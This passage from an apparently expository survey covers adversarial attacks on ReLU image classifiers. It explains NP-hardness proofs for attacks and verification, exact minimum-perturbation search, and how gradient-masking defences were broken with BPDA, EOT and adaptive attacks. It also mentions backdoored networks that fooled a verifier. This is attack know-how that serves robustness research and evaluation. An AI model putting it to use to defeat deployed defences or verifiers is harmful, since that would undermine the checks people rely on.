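| (1, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | B |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | B |

Inside the cube, the three D terms add up to at most 1.5 and the penalties are never negative. The score can reach 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1 and both clauses are true. The adversarial examples are therefore exactly the assignments that make the formula true. If a formula has no such assignment, its classifier is perfectly robust at the centre.

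The network for a formula with n variables and m clauses uses 2n + m ReLUs, or eight in this example, so a computer can build it in polynomial time. An exact attack that ran in polynomial time would then solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

PGD can fail on this network even though six of the cube's eight corners are adversarial examples. If it starts at the centre, it does not move, because all the slopes there are zero (software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero). From a random start where a, b and c are all below ½, it moves towards (0, 0, 0) until their sum drops below 1. There the slopes of the D terms and the first penalty cancel, so the score stays at 0.5 and PGD stops. The same happens near (1, 1, 0). A start nearest any of the other six corners leads to an adversarial example, so a random start succeeds three times in four and a few restarts are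 enough.

A formula with 50 variables may have only one solution among its 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) assignments. A random start then has about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of being nearest the corner that represents the solution. Penalties from several false clauses can move a run from near one corner to near another, but nobody has found a rule that always reaches the right corner in polynomial time.

### The proofs and their repairs

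In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used the OR and NOT gates above to argue that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verification here means deciding whether a network has any input that meets given linear limits and produces an output that meets others. To exclude fractions, they instead computed ReLU(η − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + η) for a very small number η and required the result to be at most η, which was supposed to keep x close to 0 or 1.

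Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that this device does not exclude any value between 0 and 1. For example, x = ½ passes because both terms are zero. Katz and colleagues repaired the device in a later version of their paper. The D terms and the single-layer network in the worked example come from Sälzer and Lange's own repair.

Sälzer and Lange also filled a gap in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had offered the input itself as the short proof of a "yes", but they had not shown that its numbers could be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of active ReLUs as the proof. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and an algorithm can find a suitable input in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from the number of possible patterns, which can reach 2ⁿ for n ReLUs. If the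 number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the problem is in P.

The claim of NP-completeness still holds after these corrections, and Sälzer and Lange found that this is true even for networks with only one hidden layer and one output. It is also true for deeper networks whose weights and constants are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value.

Finding an attack is a special case of verification in which the perturbed input must stay within a ball around the original and change class. Special cases can be easier than the general problem, but Marro and Lombardi proved that attacking a ReLU classifier is still NP-complete in every ℓp norm with p greater than 0, whether or not the attack is targeted. The theorem covers ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but not ℓ0.

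Their proof also starts at the centre of the cube with a budget of ½. In ℓ2, however, the corners of a three-dimensional cube are about 0.87 from the centre, so the attacker cannot reach them. Marro and Lombardi therefore treat any value above ½ as true and any other value as false, using a sharp threshold made from two ReLUs:

[ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ)]/μ, where z = x − ½.

Here μ is the smallest gap between two values that the input format can represent, so the result is always 0 or 1. The input (0.78, 0.22, 0.22) stands for the assignment (1, 0, 0) and is only 0.485 from the centre. The classifier gives the centre a fixed class. The proof requires inputs of limited precision, and both image files and the numbers that computers normally use meet this requirement.

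Deciding whether an input is robust, meaning that it has no adversarial example, is therefore coNP-complete. Most computer scientists also believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are right, some robust inputs have no proof of robustness that a computer could check in polynomial time, so even a better attack could not provide one when it fails.

### Approximating the smallest change

An evaluator might accept an attack that was sure to come within a known factor of the smallest change. If the factor were 2 and the attack returned a change of size 0.1, no change smaller than 0.05 could succeed. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved a limit on such guarantees. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest ℓ1 change to within a factor of

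(1 − o(1)) ln n,

where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, although the theorem concerns the limit of large networks and says nothing exact about any one size.

Weng and colleagues start from the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list. Suppose the elements are 1 to 4 and the available sets are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3}. The smallest cover is the first two sets, since no single set contains all four elements. The network has one input for each set, and all inputs start at 0. Raising an input close to 1 selects its set, and the output becomes positive only if the selected sets contain every element. The smallest ℓ1 change that makes the output positive is therefore close to the number of sets in the smallest cover, here two. An algorithm that closely approximated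 the smallest change would also closely approximate the size of the smallest cover, and earlier work had shown that approximating set cover this closely is NP-hard.

In this proof, n is the number of elements. The network also has neurons for the sets, so if n included them, the factor might be smaller by a constant multiple, but it would still grow with the logarithm of the network's size.

The limit applies equally to attacks and to certificates. An attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change and a certificate gives a lower bound, but if either bound is guaranteed to be within a given factor of the smallest change, multiplying or dividing by that factor gives the other kind of bound. Weng and colleagues also prove a stronger result under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT needs exponential time. They show that, for some constant c between 0 and 1, no algorithm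 that runs in 2^{o(nᶜ)} time can give this guarantee.

These theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every network. An attack may still come close to the smallest change on most networks that people train, as Marro and Lombardi found in experiments on small networks.

### The developer's problem

Marro and Lombardi also compare the attacker's problem with that of a developer who wants to make a model robust. With x′ restricted to the permitted changes, the two questions are:

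attacker: is there an x′ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x)?

developer: are there parameters θ such that, for every x′, f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x)?

The developer asks whether there is a θ for which every attack fails. Problems of this form, where one choice must work against every possible reply, make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. Even checking a single candidate θ means showing that no attack succeeds, which is coNP-complete. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether such a θ exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if the model has to be robust on only one input.

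For example, suppose the developer sets a switch p to 0 or 1, and the attacker then chooses a and b. If the class changes when "p and a" is true, setting p = 0 makes the model robust. If the class changes when "(p or a) and (not p or b)" is true, neither setting makes it robust, because the attacker can choose a = 1 when p = 0 and b = 1 when p = 1. The proof applies the same idea to large formulas, with some variables as parameters and the rest as inputs.

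Σ₂ᵖ contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is strictly larger. If so, the developer's problem is harder than the attacker's in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this helps explain why attacks keep breaking new defences. They point out that logic problems of the "there is, for every" kind are much harder in practice than ordinary satisfiability problems. They also list advantages for the attacker that they do not formalise: an attacker can query the finished model and concentrate on one input, while a developer must protect many inputs without losing much accuracy.

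The theorem supports this explanation less than it first appears to. A classifier that always returns the same class is robust everywhere, so finding robust parameters is trivial unless something restricts them. The proof restricts them to 0 or 1 and builds a fixed formula into the rest of the network. Ordinary training adjusts a very large number of weights and requires the model to stay accurate, but the theorem does not show that this requirement makes training hard in the same way. Some broken defences also have a simpler explanation. For example, adversarial logit pairing looked robust because its developers stopped their attacks after ten steps.

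A defence that runs while the model is in use can make attacking harder than defending. Marro and Lombardi describe one called Counter-Attack, which attacks every incoming input and refuses to answer if the attack succeeds. Suppose x′ is an adversarial example within ε of the original input x. Then x is also within ε of x′ and has a different class, so an exact attack on x′ will succeed and the system will refuse. Running this defence is NP-hard, while fooling it with changes larger than ε is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The defence also refuses unaltered inputs wherever the model is not robust. If it uses a heuristic attack, an adversarial example can get through when that attack fails.

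### Results from 2026

These proofs use networks with carefully chosen weights, but Soltanalian (2026) argues in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that adding a little random noise does not make the problem easy. The proof adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and constant of a network whose original values lie between −1 and 1. Soltanalian concludes that no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every network with this noise, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

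The construction uses four ReLUs per clause. Its highest output is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can make true. A theorem by Håstad implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas where at most nine tenths can. The difference between the highest outputs in these two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses, m. The total effect of the noise grows at the same rate but is smaller, so it changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

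Soltanalian wrote the technical report with substantial help from language models, and states in it that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Fast algorithms might still exist for special architectures or for networks where few neurons can switch between active and inactive within the budget.

Verification can be hard even for networks with few inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) considers networks with one input between 0 and 1 and a width of four neurons. Deciding whether such a network ever outputs 0 is NP-complete, and deciding whether its output is always at least ½ is coNP-complete. These networks can be hard to verify because they may have many layers. With one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, a computer can check every pattern of active and inactive neurons in polynomial time. Soltanalian found the exact maximum of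 a network with three inputs and 32 ReLUs by checking at most 8,436 points.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) also covers networks of width four, but lets them run repeatedly on their own output. Approximating the worst output to within a fixed error below ¼ is NP-hard when the number of rounds is limited to the length of the problem's description. With no limit on the rounds, no algorithm can solve the problem.

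The limited-precision arithmetic of real computers does not remove the difficulty either. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that, for networks using such arithmetic, verifying properties stated in terms of individual bits is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP. Finding an ordinary norm-limited attack on limited-precision inputs is still in NP, so this result concerns a broader set of properties.

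### Worst cases and ordinary networks

An NP-hard problem can be easy in most practical cases. Katz and colleagues expected their verifier, Reluplex, to perform badly in the worst case, but they used it to prove several properties of prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ active-inactive patterns, but Reluplex could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search. Even so, Weng and colleagues note that checking a single input on a network of this size can take a few hours.

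The problem is easy by design for some models, such as linear classifiers. Marro and Lombardi also cite a polynomial-time method for classifiers that compare a quadratic function with a threshold. The method either finds an adversarial example or proves that the model is robust.

Doldo and colleagues found that a few steps of PGD also tend to fool ordinary undefended networks. For these networks, most images have many adversarial examples nearby, and the attacker can use any of them instead of having to find the best one. By contrast, when a network is built from a formula with one solution, the only adversarial point is a single corner of a huge cube.

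Nobody has shown which of these a typical defended network resembles. Marro and Lombardi say that proving results about average difficulty would require assumptions about the training data and is very hard except in special cases. An evaluator whose attack fails on a particular model therefore cannot assume that NP-hardness is the reason.

The theorems matter most after an attack fails on an input, because the input may be robust or the attack may have missed an adversarial example. A polynomial-time procedure that could distinguish these cases for every network would solve a coNP-complete problem. Running more attacks can find some of the missed examples, but choosing the best collection of attacks is a separate NP-hard problem. There is also no general and efficient way to confirm that the attacks missed nothing, no matter how many the evaluator runs.

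Verification tools can partly get around this difficulty. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes complete verifiers from incomplete ones. A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time, but it splits the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. An incomplete verifier solves a simpler, approximate version of the problem in polynomial time, so it sometimes cannot determine whether an input is robust.

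Weng and colleagues developed two fast, incomplete methods that calculate a size below which no change can succeed. On small networks, this certified bound was two to three times smaller than the exact answer, and the methods ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. They also handled image classifiers with more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds.

An evaluator can combine such a bound with an attack. If the certificate rules out successful changes below 0.03 and the attack finds one of size 0.09, the smallest successful change lies between those values. The input is therefore robust at a budget of 0.02 and vulnerable at 0.1. At 0.05, the evaluator must either run an exact search or report that the answer is unknown.

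## How far practical attacks fall short of the exact optimum

On a small enough network, an evaluator can compute the smallest perturbation exactly and compare it with the one an attack finds. Researchers have done this for several image classifiers. The perturbations the attacks found were close to the minimum size on average, but much larger than the minimum on some images.

### Computing the smallest change

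Every part of a ReLU network is linear except the ReLUs. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each ReLU with linear constraints and one extra variable, a, that can only be 0 or 1. Let z be the ReLU's input and h its output, and suppose z stays between a negative number l and a positive number u for all permitted inputs. The constraints are

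h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The evaluator writes these constraints for every ReLU, adds the condition that a wrong class gets the highest score, and uses a solver to find the smallest perturbation that satisfies them all. The resulting problem is a mixed-integer program, which means some of its variables must be whole numbers.

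A network with one input and one ReLU shows how the solver works. Let the score be

g(x) = 0.9 − x − 4·ReLU(0.45 − x),

with class A when g is positive and class B otherwise. The original input is x = 0.5, where g = 0.4.

| Case | Range of x | Score g | Nearest input in class B | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 (ReLU off) | x ≥ 0.45 | 0.9 − x | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| a = 1 (ReLU on) | x ≤ 0.45 | 3x − 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

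The smallest adversarial change is 0.2, but a gradient attack that starts at x = 0.5 finds one twice as large. The ReLU is off at that point, so the score falls as x rises, and the attack increases x until it reaches 0.9.

To avoid checking all 2ᵏ cases for k ReLUs, a solver first lets each binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easier problem. If the easier problem has no solution better than the best one found so far, the solver discards the whole group of cases.

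Many ReLUs also don't need the variable a. At a budget of 0.04, x stays between 0.46 and 0.54, so the ReLU in the example is always off. Only undecided ReLUs, which can be on for some permitted inputs and off for others, add cases. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. Three of the four networks below used certified training, which minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss.

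| Network | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs per image | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| One hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one with more undecided ReLUs took the solver almost 40 times as long. The smallest network took the longest. More than half of its ReLUs were undecided, and the solver could not rule out any wrong class in advance.

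Finding the smallest adversarial change is harder than checking changes within a fixed budget, because the solver starts with no limit on the change's size. For this reason, *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports minimum-norm results only for smaller MNIST networks. Running an ordinary attack first helps, because the solver can then ignore any change larger than the one the attack found.

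### One leading attack against exact minima

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared exact minimum distortions with the results of the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, then a leading minimum-norm attack. CW minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that disappears once the chosen wrong class has the highest score. The network had three layers of 24 neurons, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy on MNIST. The researchers targeted each of the nine wrong classes for ten images, giving 90 problems per network and norm.

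For each problem, the CW result set an upper limit, and the verifier Reluplex checked whether a smaller change would work. A binary search narrowed the range until its ends were less than 0.001 apart. Reluplex often ran out of time, so the table covers only the problems it finished.

| Network and norm | Problems solved | Mean CW distance | Mean exact distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
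| Undefended, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

For the undefended network in ℓ1, Reluplex finished only six problems, too few to support a conclusion.

Some gaps were much larger than the average. In many cases the exact minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the CW result. When Carlini and colleagues examined the worst cases, they found that the gradient had first led the attack away from the nearest adversarial example, as in the one-input network above. If they moved the starting point slightly towards the exact solution, gradient descent found it. Random starting steps did not help much. In one dimension a random step goes the right way half the time, but in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image it rarely points close to the right direction.

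"Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples" also used exact minima to test adversarial training. Reluplex solved 35 ℓ∞ problems for both the undefended and the adversarially trained network. On those problems, the defence raised the mean smallest change that causes misclassification from 0.039 to 0.165. Because the minima are exact, no future attack can overturn that result for those problems. However, the smallest change shrank in seven of the 35, by an average of 12.8%.

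### UG100

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison and released the results as a dataset called UG100. They trained nine networks for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. For each dataset they used three architectures and three training methods: standard training, adversarial training with PGD, and adversarial training with pruning and a penalty that reduces the number of undecided ReLUs. The networks had to be small and shallow for the solver to finish, which reduced their accuracy. The MNIST networks classified 84% to 96% of unaltered images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 networks 32% to 56%.

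They attacked 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images in the ℓ∞ norm, using seven heuristic attacks:

- the fast gradient sign method
- the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD
- PGD
- DeepFool
- CW
- the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from an input the model already misclassifies and works back towards the original
- uniform random noise

For each image, they kept the smallest successful change that any of the seven attacks found. They did this once with "strong" settings, which allowed up to 5,000 iterations for several of the attacks, and once with faster "balanced" settings, usually 100 or 200 iterations.

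MIPVerify, the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues, computed the exact distances. Each problem got exploratory runs of up to 120 seconds and then, if necessary, a main run of up to two hours. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, while the balanced attacks took about eight hours on a single desktop computer.

The table gives averages over the nine networks for each dataset. An over-estimate of 4% means the attack's change was 4% larger than the true minimum.

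| | MNIST, strong | MNIST, balanced | CIFAR-10, strong | CIFAR-10, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-estimate, all seven attacks | 4.09% | 4.65% | 2.21% | 2.04% |
| Images within 1/255 of the minimum | 80% | 78% | 98% | 99% |
| R² | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Over-estimate, best single attack | 10.90% (BIM) | 11.72% (BIM) | 6.11% (DeepFool) | 6.11% (DeepFool) |
| Over-estimate, PGD alone | 10.98% | 16.23% | 19.36% | 20.18% |

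The pool's over-estimate was less than half that of the best single attack in every column. DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST its over-estimate was 21.59%, about twice that of BIM. An evaluator using only one attack would have needed to know in advance which one suited the network.

An attack that does badly alone can still improve a pool of attacks. With the strong settings on MNIST, the Brendel & Bethge attack had an over-estimate of 18.50%, worse than BIM, PGD or CW. Removing it from the pool raised the pool's over-estimate from 4.09% to 6.76%, more than removing any other attack did, evidently because it did well on images where the others did badly. Removing the fast gradient sign method or random noise did not change the pool's over-estimate.

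More computation did not always help. On CIFAR-10, the balanced pool of attacks did slightly better than the strong pool, which used more computation. The Brendel & Bethge attack alone over-estimated the optimum by an average of 51% with 200 iterations and 509% with 5,000, because the longer runs used steps a hundred times smaller.

R² measures how well a linear function of the attack's distance predicts the true distance, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. Since the pool's average R² was at least 0.99, Marro and Lombardi suggest that an evaluator could correct the over-estimate with a simple formula. The correction is less dependable for unusual images. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, they fitted a line meant to lie above the true distance for 99% of images, but it did so for only about 90% of images outside the fitting set. An evaluator would also need exact distances to fit the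 line, and these are not available for a large network.

The averages leave out problems that MIPVerify did not solve to optimality, which were 11.95% of the MNIST problems and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 problems. On one CIFAR-10 network, the solver failed on almost 44%. If the attacks also did worse on these images, the true average over-estimate is higher. Marro and Lombardi also prepared the attacks with unusual care, spending about three months choosing the strong settings by hand.

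### From distances to robust accuracy

A small error in distance can cause a large error in robust accuracy. Suppose the smallest successful change is 0.100 for every image and an attack always finds one of 0.104. The attack overestimates the distance by only 4%, but at ε = 0.102 it gives a robust accuracy of 100% when the true figure is 0%.

Tjeng and colleagues found large errors of this kind. They examined four MNIST networks that shared a small convolutional architecture but had certified training for different budgets. For every test image, they determined whether an adversarial example existed within the budget. PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the smallest successful change was close to the budget.

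| ε | Robust accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD overstated robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

### The bracket on larger networks

When exact search takes too long, an evaluator can still bound true robust accuracy. The share of images certified as robust is a lower bound, and the share that withstand every attack tried is an upper bound. The difference is the share of images whose robustness is unknown.

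The gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy depends on more than the size of the network. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, Tjeng and colleagues placed the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs between 22.40% and 22.71% at ε = 8/255. For an MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs, they could only place it between 69.19% and 85.64% at ε = 0.1.

α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier today, won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), and finished first again in 2026. It uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). For others it uses branch and bound, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026)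 explains. The verifier computes a linear function that never exceeds the network's score in the permitted region. If the function's minimum is positive, no attack can succeed. Otherwise the verifier splits the region into smaller ones, where the bound is tighter, and repeats the calculation. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these regions at once.

The one-input network shows why splitting helps. At ε = 0.19, x lies between 0.31 and 0.69. A crude bound takes the worst value of each term separately. Since 0.9 − x is at least 0.21 and 4·ReLU(0.45 − x) is at most 0.56, g is at least −0.35. This bound is negative, so it can't show whether the input is robust. Splitting the range at x = 0.45 leaves two pieces on which g is linear. Its lowest values on them are 0.03 and 0.21, both positive, so the input is robust at this budget. Without splitting, the crude bound certifies only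 budgets below 0.12. Since the gradient attack found a change of 0.4, we would know only that the smallest adversarial change is between 0.12 and 0.4. The true minimum is 0.2.

Unlike the mixed-integer encoding, branch and bound also works on networks that are not piecewise linear, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out. Verifiers can therefore handle transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models.

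*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that illustrates the gap. It uses two image transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and clean accuracies of about 60% and 62%. The perturbation budget was only 1/255. The benchmark's designers discarded every CIFAR-10 test image that they could either break using PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts or prove robust with a simple certified bound. They then chose 100 of the remaining images at random for each network.

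On each network, there were therefore at least 100 of the 10,000 test images for which the attack found no adversarial example and the simple bound could not rule one out. The range of possible values for the true robust accuracy was thus at least one percentage point wide, and possibly much wider, even at this small budget and after up to 100,000 attack steps per image. The designers think the attack had already removed most images with adversarial examples, in which case the true robust accuracy is near the top of that range. Competing verifiers had 100 seconds to settle each remaining image.

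Proofs of robustness can be wrong because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. An input very close to a class boundary may therefore be classified differently depending on the software that runs the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes an extreme case in which researchers planted backdoors in networks, and a complete verifier within α,β-CROWN wrongly reported 97% robust accuracy for all but one of the backdoors.

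### Large models and masked gradients

Nobody has exact minima for a large modern classifier, so we cannot assume the UG100 averages apply to one. Within UG100, larger networks were not harder to attack accurately. With the strong settings, attacks over-estimated the minimum by 1.5% to 2.5% on the MNIST architecture with about 80,000 parameters, and by 4.5% to 8.8% on one with about 3,000. But every network had at most two hidden layers, so the comparison is weak evidence about deep ones.

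The type of training made a more consistent difference. For all six architectures, the pool's over-estimate was larger after adversarial training than after standard training. It was largest for an adversarially trained MNIST network, at 8.76% with the strong settings and 9.50% with the balanced ones. Carlini and colleagues had found no such difference for the CW attack, but they tested only one architecture. Marro and Lombardi caution that their results may not hold for other data or defences.

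The finding is least likely to hold for defences that mask gradients. Six of the seven attacks in the pool use gradients. The seventh is random noise, which alone had an average over-estimate of 414% on MNIST and 1,207% on CIFAR-10 with the strong settings. If a defence made the gradients useless, the pool could lose most of its accuracy, because combining attacks helps only if they fail on different images, and masked gradients can make them all fail on the same ones.

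Vanishing gradients do not affect exact solvers, which work from the network's weights and do not follow the gradient of a loss. For example, multiplying all the logits by 1,000 can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero, but does not change the smallest successful perturbation. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) applies a similar idea without the computation an exact search requires. Its attack searches the regions on which a ReLU network is linear, which makes it less vulnerable to defences that suppress the gradient, though it can still miss adversarial examples.

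Carlini and colleagues propose testing a new defence on a network small enough for exact search. If the defence only makes adversarial examples harder to find, the distances found by attacks will grow while the exact minima stay about the same. When they tested adversarial training, the exact minima grew too, and CW's average error stayed at about 12%. They argue that a defence that fails on a large dataset is likely to fail on a small one too, where exact search can expose the failure. However, a defence that works on a small network may still fail on a large one, and some defences, such as those that randomise the input, cannot be encoded for the solver.

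## What accuracy after an attack leaves unknown, and tests for a weak attack

When a network is too large for exact search, an evaluator can only run an attack and count the inputs on which it fails. The count does not show why the attack failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) measured 47% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model that used the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and none of their attacks disproved the claims made by the defence's developers. At about the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, evaluators measured similar robust accuracy for three other defences, but better attacks later reduced it to almost zero for all three.

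| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under a better attack | Why the original attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | It stopped after ten steps |
| Teacher-guided curriculum | 60.15% | at most 1% | A coding error changed the model during the attack |
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 0.16% | The defence masked its gradients |

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-tested ensemble diversity in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) re-tested the curriculum method in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested k-winners-take-all in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

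There is no accepted way to predict, before running an attack, how strong it will be on a new defence. Its record on earlier defences is weak evidence, because no attack is strongest on every model. Researchers have instead devised tests for signs that an attack went wrong on a particular model.

### Gradient masking and the defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows unavoidably from the design of a defence, whether or not the developer intended it. They describe three kinds and a way around each:

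- **Shattered gradients.** Some step in the model, such as rounding, has no useful slope, or the arithmetic breaks down. The attacker computes the output with the real model but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This technique is called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation).
- **Stochastic gradients.** The model uses random numbers, so its gradient changes every time. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called EOT (expectation over transformation).
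- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence runs a long series of calculations before it classifies the input, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows enormously on the way back. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient does not have to pass through those calculations.

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from papers accepted to the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The other two defences were adversarial training and a variant of it, and the claims about them held up.

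One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, as does every other value above 0.6 and up to 0.7. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the encoding unchanged, and a slightly larger one flips a whole digit, so the encoding's slope is zero almost everywhere. The developers wrote their own attack for this encoding, trained a model against it, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

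Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy with the developers' attack, then used BPDA to lower it to 30%. A model adversarially trained without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against a weak attack, which did not make the model robust to a stronger one. The developers' own results had suggested that their white-box attack was weak, because it left accuracy at 80% while adversarial examples made on a different model lowered it to 67%.

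Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its developers called an attack over a larger set of random choices "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with EOT and reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to 0%. The attacker does not have to try every random choice, because an image that fools the model under a moderate number of them usually fools it under the rest.

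### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they re-tested thirteen recent defences from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, they substantially reduced the accuracy of every one without needing new techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence and had not adapted it to their own.

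Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas and kept only one of any pair they expected to fail in the same way. This was not a random sample, so we can't infer from the result what share of all published defences would fail. But it shows that an adaptive attack run by a defence's own developers was not a dependable test, even for work that independent reviewers had accepted at conferences.

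k-winners-take-all is a defence designed to make gradients useless. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and a layer computes 0.90, 0.80 and 0.79. The next layer receives 0.90, 0.80 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.81, the next layer receives 0.90, 0 and 0.81. Many such switches make the loss jump as the image changes. The gradient describes only how the loss changes between jumps, so it cannot point towards a jump that would cause an error.

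The developers had tested the defence with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and with adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues first tried PGD with 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at every step, which smoothed out plateaus in the loss and revealed its overall slope. After 100 steps, or about 2 million gradients per image, the adversarially trained version had 0.16% accuracy. The version without adversarial training fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0%.

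An attack can also optimise its loss perfectly and still fail if the loss does not measure what the attacker needs. One of the thirteen defences adds noise to an input and rejects it if the logits change in an unusual way. This catches both the borderline examples that minimum-norm attacks return, because noise often changes their class, and the overconfident examples that PGD returns. Running PGD for longer only makes the model more confident, so a convergence check would not have exposed the problem.

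Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an altered image whose logits, averaged over the noise, matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The defence's developers had claimed it could detect 71.4% of attacks at ε = 8/255. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected none of the altered images.

### Sanity checks

Some results are impossible or nearly impossible if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues listed five of them as warning signs of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues included them in their 2019 guidelines for evaluators.

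| Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|
| An attack with many steps does better than one with a single step | It can take the same first step and then improve on it |
| A larger budget gives a higher success rate | Every change within the smaller budget is still allowed |
| An attack with no limit on ε always succeeds | The attacker can replace the image with one from another class |
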